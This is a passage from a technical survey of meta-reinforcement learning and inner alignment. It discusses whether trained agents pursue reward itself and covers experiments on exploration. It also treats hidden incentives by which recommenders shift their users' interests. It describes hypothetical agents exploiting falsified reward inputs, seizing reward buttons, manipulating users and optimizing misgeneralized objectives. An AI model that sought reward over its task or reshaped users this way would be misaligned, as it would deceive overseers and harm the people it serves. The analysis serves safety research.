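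If engineers added the fake machine to training trials with two ordinary machines, a network that always chose the fake would earn nothing, while a player who knew the better ordinary machine would average about 67 coins in 100 pulls. The outer loop would push the network to avoid the fake as soon as it could recognize it. The finished network might then pursue coins or the training reward, or it might pursue the reward input with a learned exception for that fake. To tell which, researchers would have to build another machine that was not used in training.

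Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposes a closely related experiment. Researchers would train an agent that observes the reward from its previous step, then alter the observed reward at test time and measure which reward the agent optimizes. They would compare it with an agent that sees no reward and with one that is shown in advance what each available action would earn. Hubinger wants to know whether training writes a goal into the weights (*internalization*) or makes the agent refer to something in its surroundings (*modeling*). In the discussion below the proposal, he predicts that an agent with an internalized goal would either keep optimizing the original reward or do badly on both rewards, while an agent that relied purely on modeling would optimize the altered one.

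A bandit task is poorly suited to this test. Suppose one machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the researchers invert the reward input so that the network receives 0 for a coin and 1 for a miss. Any network that has learned to play bandits well will settle on the machine that pays out 10% of the time. Hubinger's criterion would count this as optimizing the altered reward, but a network that pursued coins and had no other evidence about them would be misled into the same choice. The test is more informative in a maze, where the agent can see the target that the original reward represented.

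### Turner's argument and the exception for agents that see reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, is the best-known argument against the assumption, made in many descriptions of reinforcement learning, that a trained agent tries to maximize reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The fake machine with the camera offers this kind of choice. Under Turner's definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward or searching for it.

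In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action. Those computations are mostly about trash, cans and movements, because the network is processing these things as it works. Training therefore builds a tendency to put trash away. If the AI later figures out what the button does, it will have no trained tendency to seek presses, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. He adds that an AI that aims to put trash away would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead.

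Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at high reward. His example is that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at genetic fitness. He also points out that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies reward, such as the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' thought experiment.

This second reply makes the same point as the equality of the three quantities in the bandit. If training scores cannot favor reward over the things that accompany it, they cannot favor the reverse either. Turner's positive case rests instead on his expectation that an agent will acquire goals related to the task before any computations about reward, and that those earlier goals will remain dominant.

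This order is plausible for the trash robot but much less so for a bandit network, because the reward input is present from the first step of training and is the only input with information about which arm is better. The computations that lead to good pulls have to process it. A network that receives no separate observation of coins has no equivalent of the trash around which its first tendencies could form.

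In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which don't learn a model of the environment to plan with. These bandit networks fall within this limit, since both RL² and the network of Wang and colleagues have an outer loop of this type. In the essay itself, Turner allows that a broad range of training tasks might strengthen computations about reward, because they would help with all the tasks, while each task-specific computation would help with only one.

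Several critics have made an exception to Turner's claim for agents that receive their reward as an input. In 2019, a commenter on Hubinger's proposal had already suggested that an agent without direct access to its rewards in training is less likely to become a reward maximizer. Later critics of Turner's essay drew on meta-learning and compared two networks trained by the same policy-gradient method. One network has no inputs, and it learns in training to pull the left arm, which gives the reward. If someone then swaps the arms, it keeps pulling left until further training changes its weights. The other network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and its training includes swaps. After a few unrewarded pulls, it switches arms without any change to its weights. These critics conclude that an outer algorithm with no model of reward can produce an inner algorithm that does optimize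 reward.

The comparison shows that properties of the outer algorithm need not carry over to the inner one. It is weaker evidence about what the inner algorithm pursues, because a network that pursued coins and one that pursued the reward input would both change arms after a few misses. A simple rule such as "switch after five misses in a row" would produce the same behavior without estimating future reward. The behavior doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the network never has to choose between reward and the task.

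Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reward". One reviewer of Turner's essay complained that "maximizing reward" is not well defined because it could mean several things. Turner's argument is mainly about agents that value the reward signal itself, as when an AI wants its button pressed. The critics mostly mean an inner learner that adjusts its actions to get more of the reward its environment provides. A bandit network could fit the critics' description and still abandon the fake machine when a camera shows an empty tray.

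The variety of tasks may affect how likely training is to produce a reward seeker. *Physics of RL* (2026) studies this in a toy mathematical model, where a reward seeker is loosely an agent that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. Each attempt at a task either involves such reasoning or relies on local skills, and both routes can in principle reach a perfect score. A route becomes more common if it earns more reward than the other, and it improves faster the more the agent uses it. What the agent learns in one environment also carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills, then training on enough environments makes it dominant, even if it was rare at first.

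Meta-reinforcement learning seems to fit the favorable case. A rule such as "repeat what gave high readings" helps on every bandit, while "pull left" helps on only about half of them. But the model's author calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that progress on one route does not help the other. The model's reward seekers also reason explicitly about the grading process, and nobody has shown that a 48-unit bandit network does this.

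A commenter on that work separates the question of whether the agent plans ahead from whether it treats the process that assigns reward as fixed or as a part of the environment it can alter. The fake machine tests only whether the network will exploit a false reading. A network could do this without planning, by repeating whatever preceded a high number.

### Leike's version without a reward input

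A network can learn within a trial even if it never observes its reward. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists four conditions for the kind of learning seen in RL². The agent needs a persistent memory, training on a distribution of tasks, observations that correlate with its past actions, and observations that correlate with reward. Observing the reward directly satisfies the last condition, but so does seeing a target in a maze.

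*What is inner alignment?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike, describes what he calls *rewardless meta-RL*. A trial runs as in RL², except that the network receives observations but no rewards. At the end of the trial, the training program applies a reward function to what happened, adds up the discounted rewards, and uses the total to update the weights. At test time there are no rewards anywhere in the system.

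To do well, the network has to adjust its behavior between episodes without being told how the last one went, so it must learn which observations go with high reward. Leike concludes that it can succeed only if it learns a representation of the reward function used in training. In a neural network this representation will usually be implicit, so engineers may not be able to find or inspect it. He defines inner misalignment as a mismatch between the policy's implicitly represented reward function and the desired reward function on the task at test time.

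Leike's own example is a bandit in which a pull returns a list of numbers $o\in\mathbb{R}^n$ instead of a reward. The reward is $r=f(o)$, where $f$ is a fixed function available to the training program but not to the network. Since $f$ is the same for all training bandits, the network can learn an approximation $\hat{f}$ and store it in its weights. On a new bandit, it can try the arms, use $\hat{f}$ to estimate their rewards from the observations, and choose the arm with the highest estimate. Leike supposes that the test bandits work the same way but return observations from a different distribution. The approximation may be poor there, because training never corrected it for such inputs, and the network would then optimize the wrong function.

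For example, suppose each pull of a bandit arm returns two numbers, the first of which is the reward, and the two are always equal in training. The network could learn to treat either number as the reward. At test time, the left arm returns (0.9, 0.1) and the right arm returns (0.2, 0.8). A network that learned to use the second number will try both arms and settle on the right one, earning a total reward of about 20 over 100 pulls instead of the roughly 90 available from the left arm. Its exploration and memory still work as they did in training, and its only error is comparing the arms by the second number.

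Leike infers from good performance that the network represents the reward function, but this inference needs some qualification. If an arm always returns the same observation, the network only needs to rank the arms correctly, and any increasing function of $f$ will do that. If observations vary from pull to pull, the network has to compare averages, which constrains $\hat{f}$ more, though it could still differ from $f$ by a constant or a positive scale factor. A "match" between $\hat{f}$ and $f$ should therefore mean that they lead to the same choices. Good performance shows only that the network's choices depend on its observations in roughly the way that $f$ requires, not that some part of the network computes $\hat{f}$ as a separate quantity.

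Rewardless meta-RL nevertheless narrows the list of candidate objectives, because the network has no reward input to pursue. In RL², the reward input lets the network leave the evaluation of each outcome to the environment. If the symbols on the machines change, the reward is still correct, and the network can go on learning from it. A rewardless network has to evaluate outcomes by a standard stored in its weights, so it can misjudge them when its observations are unfamiliar. A fake machine that falsifies the reward input can't fool a rewardless network, which has no such input, but one that returns misleading observations could.

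Leike thinks that inner misalignment will be most surprising where nobody thinks of the task as reinforcement learning. Suppose that a system learns to play new board games from written rules, with reward only in training. When people later make up games and describe them in an unfamiliar way, perhaps in another language, it may misunderstand how to win. It could then plan its moves well and still lose. (The best real example he had seen was a maze agent that followed an object's color instead of its shape.)

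The system can also cause the change in its tasks. In Leike's hypothetical example, the game-playing system drives away some users with toxic language, and the remaining users prefer different games, whose winning conditions it misunderstands. He calls this *auto-induced distributional shift*. The designers may have tested the system on the games people were playing at release, but its behavior has since changed what people play.

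### Retraining as a remedy

Leike proposes retraining the policy on the new tasks, using a reward function that the designers trust there. In the two-number bandit, a training program that still had access to $f$ would give low scores for the right arm, and further updates would correct the network's standard. He argues that this reduces inner alignment to problems that designers already have to solve for outer alignment, which means giving the system the right training objective. They need a reliable way to evaluate the policy's behavior on the new tasks, and a way to detect that the tasks have changed. Where mistakes could do serious harm, they also need *safe exploration*, so that the policy avoids dangerous states before retraining has corrected it.

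These conditions are hard to meet. The definition assumes a system that has no rewards at test time, and the remedy is to supply them again. This is easy in the bandit, because $f$ is a fixed, hand-written function. In harder cases, the reward may come from a model trained on human feedback, which can also go wrong on unfamiliar tasks. Leike says designers have to update the reward model quickly enough, or the policy will overfit to its errors, as happened in earlier experiments on Atari games. If the policy is changing the tasks, they may change faster than the designers can update the model.

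The policy also continues to act on the wrong standard between the change in tasks and the next round of retraining. If the new tasks include bandits in which the two numbers differ, retraining will separate those two standards, but it cannot separate $f$ from any other function that agrees with it on all the new observations. Leike doubts that the failures he describes would surprise people who have worked on meta-reinforcement learning. He considers demonstrating failures that would surprise practitioners the most important milestone for this research.

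## Exploration and the span over which reward is counted

The outer objective counts only coins, so when a trained bandit network pulls an arm that looks worse on the evidence so far, training can have favored that pull only for the coins that came after it, even though the network may seem to have information as a second goal. The number of later coins that count depends on the span over which the outer loop adds up reward.

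### A safe arm and an uncertain arm

Suppose one arm always pays 0.6 coins. The other pays one coin or nothing, and its chance of paying is either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely at the start of a trial. The first pull of the uncertain arm pays 0.5 coins on average, 0.1 less than the safe arm.

That pull also provides evidence. After a win, the uncertain arm is 90% likely to be the good kind, so its next pull yields $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ coins on average. After a loss, the same calculation gives 0.18, and the player should go back to the safe arm. A win and a loss are equally likely on the first pull. A player who stays after a win and leaves after a loss can therefore expect $\tfrac12(0.82)+\tfrac12(0.6)=0.71$ coins from each later pull. Over $n$ pulls, the two strategies yield

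$$V_{\text{safe}}=0.6\,n,\qquad V_{\text{try}}=0.5+0.71\,(n-1)$$

| Pulls that count | Always the safe arm | Try the uncertain arm once, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.89 |
| Only the second of two | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Trying the uncertain arm costs 0.10 coins once and earns an extra 0.11 on every later pull. Over two pulls, the net gain is 0.01 coins, and a discount factor below about 0.91 turns it into a loss. The gain grows to 0.89 coins over ten pulls. A Bayes-optimal player would earn more than 6.89 coins over those ten pulls because it would keep learning after the first one.

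If only the second pull counts, coins lost on the first are not counted, so trying the uncertain arm would be the better choice even if it cost the player ten coins.

The arms are the same in every row, and only the rule for adding up reward changes. That change is enough to explain why a network trained on single pulls should take the safe arm while one trained on ten pulls should try the other, without assuming that the networks differ in curiosity.

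### An arm that pays in information

In Wang and colleagues' linked-arm bandits, a network could learn which arm was better while always pulling the arm it expected to pay most. For their third experiment, they designed a bandit in which learning efficiently requires giving up immediate reward. It has eleven arms with fixed payouts. One of the first ten is the target and pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays 0.1 times the target's number, from 0.1 to 1, so a payout of 0.2 means the target is arm 2. The target changes from trial to trial, but the informative arm is always the eleventh.

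On the first pull, the informative arm gives an average reward of 0.55, while an arm picked at random from the other ten gives 1.4. A trial lasts five pulls. A player who starts with the informative arm and then pulls the target four times collects 20.55 on average. A player who searches the ten arms one by one, and stays with the target after finding it, collects 11 on average.

The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then pulled the target arm for the rest of the trial. Thompson sampling searched the ten arms instead, even though Wang and colleagues had given it the correct prior. It always pulls the arm that is best under its current guess, and the informative arm is not the best under any guess.

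The result rules out a simple rule such as "repeat whatever gave a high reward". The network leaves the informative arm whether its reward was 0.1 or 1, and uses that reward only to choose the next arm. But the experiment doesn't show that the network pulls arm 11 because it is informative. The informative arm never moves, so "pull arm 11 first" could be a fixed opening move that training has stored in the weights.

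### When the outer loop fails to find exploration

The outer loop may fail to produce exploration even when the outer objective favors it. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trained RL² on bandits with one arm that always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average zero across bandits, but the best of them usually gives much more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, four of five training runs produced a network that pulled only the 0.5 arm and collected exactly 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling.

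When Norman and Clune lowered the safe arm's reward to zero, RL² explored and earned a high total reward, more than it had earned when the safe arm's reward was positive.

Their explanation is that exploration increases reward only if the agent reliably uses what it finds, and a new network can't yet do this. In the safe-arm example, suppose a network tries the uncertain arm and then, on each later pull, makes the right choice (stay after a win, leave after a loss) with probability $q$. The right choice yields 0.71 coins on average and the wrong one 0.39, so the average yield of a later pull is $0.71q+0.39(1-q)$. Over ten pulls, a network that chooses at random ($q=0.5$) collects an average of 5.45 coins, compared with 6.00 from the safe arm alone. Exploration beats the safe arm only when $q$ exceeds about 0.69, or 0.97 in a two-pull game. Early in training, the policy gradient therefore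 makes the network less likely to try the uncertain arm. Once the network stops trying that arm, it no longer gets the experience it needs to learn to use the result.

This may also explain why Wang and colleagues' network succeeded. In their bandit, pulling the informative arm yields 0.85 less reward on average than a random pull among the other ten, but following its clue yields 3.6 more than a random pull on each of the four later pulls. A network that otherwise pulls at random makes up the difference if it follows the clue on only about 6% of those later pulls. The training bonus for random choices would also have kept the network trying the informative arm for a while.

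Norman and Clune suspect that AdA has the same weakness as RL², because AdA's designers observed that it always maximized reward in the current episode. If they are right, AdA's training worlds may have contained few tasks in which giving up reward in one episode leads to more reward later.

A network may therefore never explore, even when its training objective strongly favors exploration. Researchers have responded by changing the objective, mostly so that reward lost while exploring no longer counts against the agent.

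### E-RL²: leaving out the early rewards

The simplest change comes from Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, E-RL², designates some episodes in each trial as exploration episodes. The network still receives their rewards as inputs, but the training program counts those rewards as zero when it computes the weight updates. In terms of the two copies of the reward,

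$$r^{\text{in}}_t=r_t,\qquad r^{\text{train}}_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{in an exploration episode}\\ r_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With one exploration pull and one ordinary pull, this is the last row of the safe-arm table. Here the two copies of the reward differ during training. In exploration episodes, the outer loop credits a high reward input only for what it leads to later.

Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² in Krazy World, a grid world with eight types of tile, including some that give a reward, kill the agent or make it slide. The color of each type and the effects of the movement commands can change between tasks, so the agent has to find out how each new world works. E-RL² reached the highest final score of the four methods they compared. RL² did comparatively poorly, and its results varied widely. The researchers saw it find one goal square and then stop exploring, although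 a world can contain several. In a second set of tasks, 20-by-20 mazes, E-RL² solved many, while RL² solved them only sporadically.

The comparison somewhat favors E-RL². Both agents played three exploration episodes, and the reported score came from the fourth and fifth. E-RL² training counts only the reward from those last two episodes, while RL² training counts reward from all episodes and so encourages the agent to collect some of it early.

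*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that leaving out the early rewards makes the training signal sparser, though it may help when pursuing immediate reward would prevent exploration. Leaving them out also only partly solves the problem of unreliable exploitation. In the two-pull bandit, ignoring the first reward lowers the required reliability $q$ from 0.97 to about 0.66, which a network that chooses at random still cannot reach.

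### DREAM: rewarding information about the task

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. To learn which information is useful, an agent must already be able to use information, but it can't learn to do that until it has gathered some. In the paper's example, a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen gains nothing from finding the ingredients if it can't cook, but it can't practice cooking until it finds them.

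Their method, DREAM, avoids the problem by giving each training task an identification number. One policy learns to solve the tasks using this number, so it doesn't need to explore. The policy receives the number as a code $z$, and training penalizes every bit of information that $z$ carries about the number. Ideally, $z$ then contains only the information the policy needs to earn reward. In a kitchen, that would include where the ingredients are but not the color of the walls.

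A separate exploration policy then learns to behave in ways that reveal $z$. Its training reward for a step is

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\frac{d(z\mid \tau_{0:t+1})}{d(z\mid \tau_{0:t})}\right]-c$$

where $\tau_{0:t}$ is the exploration history up to step $t$, and $d$ is a learned decoder that estimates how likely each code is given that history. A step earns reward if it makes the correct code look more likely than before. The small constant $c$ penalizes long exploration. On a new task, whose number would be meaningless to the network, the decoder estimates $z$ from the exploration episode and passes it to the other policy.

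In the safe-arm bandit, $z$ would have to record whether the uncertain arm is the good kind. With an accurate decoder, the first pull of that arm provides 0.53 bits of information on average, and a pull of the safe arm provides none. If the safe arm paid 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would be the right choice whether or not the uncertain arm was the good kind. $z$ could then omit the uncertain arm's type, and the exploration policy would no longer be rewarded for finding it out. DREAM thus explicitly rewards exploration for gaining information, but only information that is useful for earning reward in the task.

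Liu and colleagues tested this in a grid world where four colored buses lead to four possible goals and gray buses never help. The colored buses' destinations change from task to task, and the agent has one exploration episode before it must reach a goal. DREAM learned to ride the colored buses during exploration, ignore the gray ones, and then take the right bus to the goal. Without the penalty on the code, the agent wasted its exploration on gray buses. E-RL² earned no more than an agent that doesn't explore, because it walked to the goal. In another version, a map shows all the destinations, and only DREAM learned to consult it.

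A cooking task gave a similar result. DREAM checked the contents of each fridge before it cooked and earned nearly the maximum return, even with a combination of ingredients it had not seen in training. E-RL²'s returns were 3.8 times lower. In a 3D task, the agent had to walk around a barrier to read a sign that showed which color of object to collect. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The methods that train exploration through later reward learned to avoid all the objects, because picking one without reading the sign is at least as likely to be penalized as rewarded.

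Liu and colleagues also prove that DREAM's two objectives are compatible with the original one. If the networks can represent the necessary policies and one exploration episode is long enough to reveal everything relevant, the policies that are best for those two objectives earn the maximum return in the episodes that follow. The proof doesn't count reward lost during exploration, so it can't be used to judge whether the information gained was worth that loss.

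### First-Explore: two policies and a later decision

Norman and Clune do count that loss, but only after training. Their method, First-Explore, trains one policy to get as much reward as possible in the next episode, given what exploration has revealed. It trains a second policy to produce episodes that help the first get more reward. The two policies share every layer of the network except the last. After training, the researchers test which number of exploration episodes gives the highest total reward over a whole trial, and fix that number for new tasks.

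The exploration policy therefore gets credit for useful information even when gathering it loses more reward than the information later adds over the trial. The researchers use the trial's total reward only to choose the number of exploration episodes, after the network has learned to exploit.

Besides the bandit, they tested the method on two tasks in which most unexplored rewards are bad. In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves around a grid without seeing what is in it, and each reward it comes across is a random number between −4 and 2. In Ray Maze, it can see where the rewards are but not their values, which are +1 in 30% of cases and −1 otherwise. They compared First-Explore with VariBAD, which learns to infer the task separately from learning to act, and HyperX, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar states and shrinks it to zero during training. The table shows average total reward.

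| Method | Bandit with a safe arm | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

(Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because neither did well even when the safe arm paid nothing.)

In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot and never move, which guarantees a score of zero. First-Explore lost reward at first by visiting unknown locations, then returned to the good ones. It averaged 0.47, not far below 0.64, an upper limit on any agent's average.

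These scores don't isolate the effect of the separate objectives, because First-Explore also uses a different training algorithm, which imitates the network's own most successful episodes. First-Explore beat the other methods even in versions of the tasks that don't require giving up early reward. Changes in the comparison methods' scores are better evidence. RL² improved greatly in the bandit when the safe arm gave no reward, and all three comparison methods improved in Dark Treasure Rooms when no reward was negative. This indicates that the need to give up early reward had held them back.

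Ignoring negative rewards during exploration is also dangerous. Norman and Clune warn that their exploration policy does not avoid them, so penalties for unsafe actions would have little effect on it. For example, a robot cook trying a new recipe might injure someone despite a penalty for doing so. Norman and Clune suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the exploration objective.

### Exploration from a greedy objective

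Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, take the opposite approach. They use an objective they call greedy because it contains only reward from the task, with no bonus for novelty or information. They propose that for exploration to emerge under this objective, the task has to repeat, the agent needs a memory, and training has to give early actions credit for later reward.

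Their agent is Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, which they trained further to estimate the value of each action from a record of past actions and rewards. The training data came from random play. After each episode, the task changed with probability $1/n$, so each task lasted $n$ episodes on average. A score of 0 means average random play, and 1 means play with full knowledge of the task.

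In three-armed bandits, the score was 0.70 when a task lasted 30 pulls on average, 0.51 when it lasted ten, and 0.33 when it lasted three. When every pull was on a new bandit, the score was 0.04, indistinguishable from random play. Reducing the memory from 1,024 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) to 32 also lowered the score to about zero.

The agent did about as well without the third condition. To remove it, the discount between episodes was set to zero, so training gave a pull credit only for its own coin, as in the one-pull row of the safe-arm table. Across repeated runs on the same bandit, the agent's choices varied a lot at first and then became more consistent, which Rentschler and Roberts interpret as exploration followed by exploitation. They suggest that the network's value estimates vary with the details of its context almost like random draws from the range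 of plausible payouts. Choosing the highest estimate would then be a rough form of Thompson sampling. They call this *pseudo-Thompson sampling* and acknowledge that it has no theoretical basis yet.

A simpler explanation is that the agent always took the arm with the highest estimated payout. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the network's context with randomly generated episodes, which differed from run to run. These differences alone could lead such an agent to make different choices in different runs, and its choices would become more consistent as it saw more payouts.

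The scores don't rule this out either. In the five-armed bandits of Duan and colleagues, the greedy strategy closed about three quarters of the gap between random play and play with full knowledge of the arms in 100 pulls, because a few misses lower an arm's estimate and make the strategy switch. Rentschler and Roberts compared their agent with Thompson sampling and with a strategy that sometimes picks an arm at random, but not with a purely greedy strategy. Their result shows that an agent can do well in simple bandits without credit for later reward, but not that it explores in the sense of giving up reward for information.

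Credit for later reward did matter in a grid world with holes to avoid and a goal to find, where the score was 0.67 with it and 0.41 without it. Finding the goal takes a sequence of moves, which a random-looking value estimate may not be enough to produce.

### Would the habit outlast its usefulness?

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information". By this definition, an observer can't identify exploration from behavior alone, because the same pull could come from an estimate of future coins, a goal of gathering information, or a fixed habit. These explanations predict different behavior once information no longer helps earn coins. A network that explores only to earn coins should stop, while one that has information as a goal should continue as long as there is something left to learn. One that acts from habit may continue even when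 nothing is left to learn.

No published experiment seems to test this directly. The closest used a bandit that changed after every pull, so what a pull revealed had no later use. But the researchers trained a network for that condition, so the result doesn't show what a network trained on longer tasks would do under it. The score is also uninformative, because every strategy averages the same as random play when all arms have the same expected payout and each pull is on a new bandit.

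Cutting a trial short would not be a fair test. In the ten-pull trials used for training, nine more pulls always followed the first, so trying the uncertain arm is the right choice given that training. Researchers would need to give the network the number of pulls remaining as an input and vary that number during training. They could then test it on trials with one pull left, a value they had left out of training. Even then, a network that tried the uncertain arm might only have failed to generalize to the new value.

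Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit would allow a cleaner version. Suppose a light showed which arm was the target in some training trials, and the network learned to choose that arm immediately. In other trials, a sound gave the same information. The test would pair the light with changes that had never occurred with it, such as a different range of payouts. If the network still chose arm 11 first, it would be giving up coins for information it already had. A habit of starting with that arm would explain the choice, but an interest in coins or new information would not.

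Some systems are designed to keep exploring even after it stops being useful. UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, tried every arm once in the eleven-armed bandit even if it had already found the target. First-Explore always completes its fixed number of exploration episodes, even if the agent could learn everything from the first one. Norman and Clune suggest training a classifier to determine when to stop. They also expect that with a sufficiently varied curriculum, the exploration policy could develop something like curiosity. That would be more interesting, because the curiosity would come from training and might carry over to tasks where it doesn't help.

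Any tendency to explore that a network acquires in training comes from some outer objective. Stadie and colleagues end their paper by hoping that future agents will truly "want" to explore, instead of being "forced to explore by mathematical trickery in their objectives", but an objective that rewards information is as much a mathematical device as one that leaves out early rewards. Whether a trained network can be said to want to explore depends on what it does when exploring no longer increases its reward.

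### Learners that act for a future they were built to ignore

In the examples so far, designers wanted agents to give up reward now for more later, but sometimes they don't want this. A news recommender should predict what its current readers will click on, not change them to make them easier to predict. One way to discourage this is to train the system only on its immediate performance.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this safeguard can fail when a second optimization process is added around the first. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would learn this behavior at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. For a recommender trained on immediate clicks, an incentive to change its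 readers may be present but hidden, because training never connects a recommendation with later changes in the audience.

Krueger and colleagues built two small test environments. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the average loss at any one step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance at the next step. Each such prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average loss at that step but removes the other number's variance, $\sigma^2$, from the loss at the next step, so it lowers the total loss in the long run if $\sigma^2$ is large enough. A learner that considers only the current step gains nothing from it.

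The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting earns more reward in the current round, but cooperating increases the reward in the next. Suppose cooperating loses the agent one point now and gains it two in the next round. An agent that always cooperates then earns one point more per round than one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round should matter, and an agent passes the test if it consistently defects.

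The added process was *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it compares their performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights and settings, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the prediction task, the comparison used the loss at the last step of each interval.

Ordinary gradient descent passed both tests, but adding population-based training often led to high failure rates, even though the loss and rewards were unchanged. If a learner happens to predict more than 0.5 for a while, its other number becomes easier to predict, so its loss at the end of the interval is lower and the selection process copies that learner. Each learner's update rule still uses only the current step. Selection covers a longer span because it compares learners after their earlier actions have had an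 effect.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in some cases. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, and it is risky to infer a learner's effective time span from that setting alone.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose choices affect its users' interests and which users stay. With population-based training, users' interests changed earlier, faster and more. The user base also changed more for the same level of accuracy. The simulation shows that adding a selection process can make such changes larger without any change to the performance measure. It doesn't show how strongly real recommenders change their users, because the researchers built these effects into it.

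Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. Several learners run in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and swap places at every step. A learner that makes the next step easier then benefits whichever learner comes next instead of itself. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. This worked in both small tests but not in the news simulation. It also requires that the copies not influence each other, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that other remedies are needed.

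### Why RL² has no reason to act across trials

An RL² agent may give up coins in one episode to earn more in the next. It could in principle also give up coins in one trial for the benefit of later trials, but its standard training setup removes the reason to do so. The program draws each task independently of anything the agent has done, and resets the agent's memory before the next trial. For fixed weights, the expected total over $K$ trials is therefore

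$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right]=K\,J(\theta)$$

where $G_k$ is the return of trial $k$. Nothing the agent does in one trial affects any other term of the sum, so even an outer loop that counted reward over the whole of training would favor the same policy. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to act across trials is absent.

Because the tasks are independent, the agent's actions can't improve its future tasks, and the memory reset prevents it from using information from earlier trials, which would matter if successive tasks were similar. Resetting the memory is not enough if actions can influence later tasks. For example, if the program gave the agent better machines whenever it had pulled the safe arm in the previous trial, a network with no memory of that trial could still benefit from a fixed tendency to pull the safe arm.

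In such a setup, the outer loop's credit assignment would still offer some protection. RL² sums rewards within a trial, so a policy gradient gives an action no credit for its effect on the next trial, and the incentive would normally stay hidden. Selecting among whole agents after many trials could reveal it. Researchers often do something similar by hand. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported only their best training configurations. This did no harm in their bandit experiments because the tasks were independent, so there was no incentive to reveal.

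Large systems do not always meet the independence assumption. AdA's regret-based curriculum makes later tasks depend on how the agent performed in earlier trials, so an agent that kept failing at tasks it could solve might continue to receive them. Returns that stop at the end of a trial do not reward this strategy, but designers who added population-based training to this kind of curriculum could no longer rely on the end of the trial to prevent it from being rewarded.

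## Algorithm distillation: learning to improve by imitation

In all the systems described so far, the outer loop selected weights according to some kind of reward. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only to predict another learner's next action, leaving reward out of the outer objective. On new tasks, with its weights fixed, the transformer still earned more reward over successive episodes.

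### Recording a learner

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the *source algorithm*, learns many tasks separately, starting each from scratch and updating its weights as it learns. For each task, the researchers save a *learning history* of every observation, action and reward, from the early episodes, when the algorithm performs poorly, to the late ones, when it performs well. They then train one transformer on all the histories. Each training example is a stretch of one history that spans several episodes, and the transformer learns to predict each action from what came earlier in the stretch.

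To test the transformer, the researchers freeze its weights, pick a new task and start with an empty context. Its predicted probabilities serve as the policy. Each action joins the context along with the reward and observation that follow it, and once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

The return can rise because play improves over the course of the recorded histories. Suppose the context holds four episodes, one of which reached the goal. In the recorded histories, learners at that stage soon reached the goal slightly more often than one time in four, so the most accurate prediction is the action of a slightly better player. The transformer takes that action, so its new episodes are a little better on average than the ones they replace in the context, and the process repeats from a higher level of play. Laskin and colleagues say the transformer learns a *policy improvement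 operator*, a procedure that turns a record of play into better play.

### A loss without reward

With $N$ histories, the outer loop minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\!\left(a^{(n)}_t\;\middle|\;\tau^{(n)}_{<t},\,o^{(n)}_t\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that the source algorithm took at step $t$ of history $n$, $o_t$ is what it observed at that step, and $\tau_{<t}$ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards. The loss is low if the transformer gives high probability to the recorded actions. It contains no sum of rewards and no measure of how good an action was, so a recorded step into a corner counts as much as a recorded step onto the goal. Reward enters only through $\tau_{<t}$, which the transformer receives as input.

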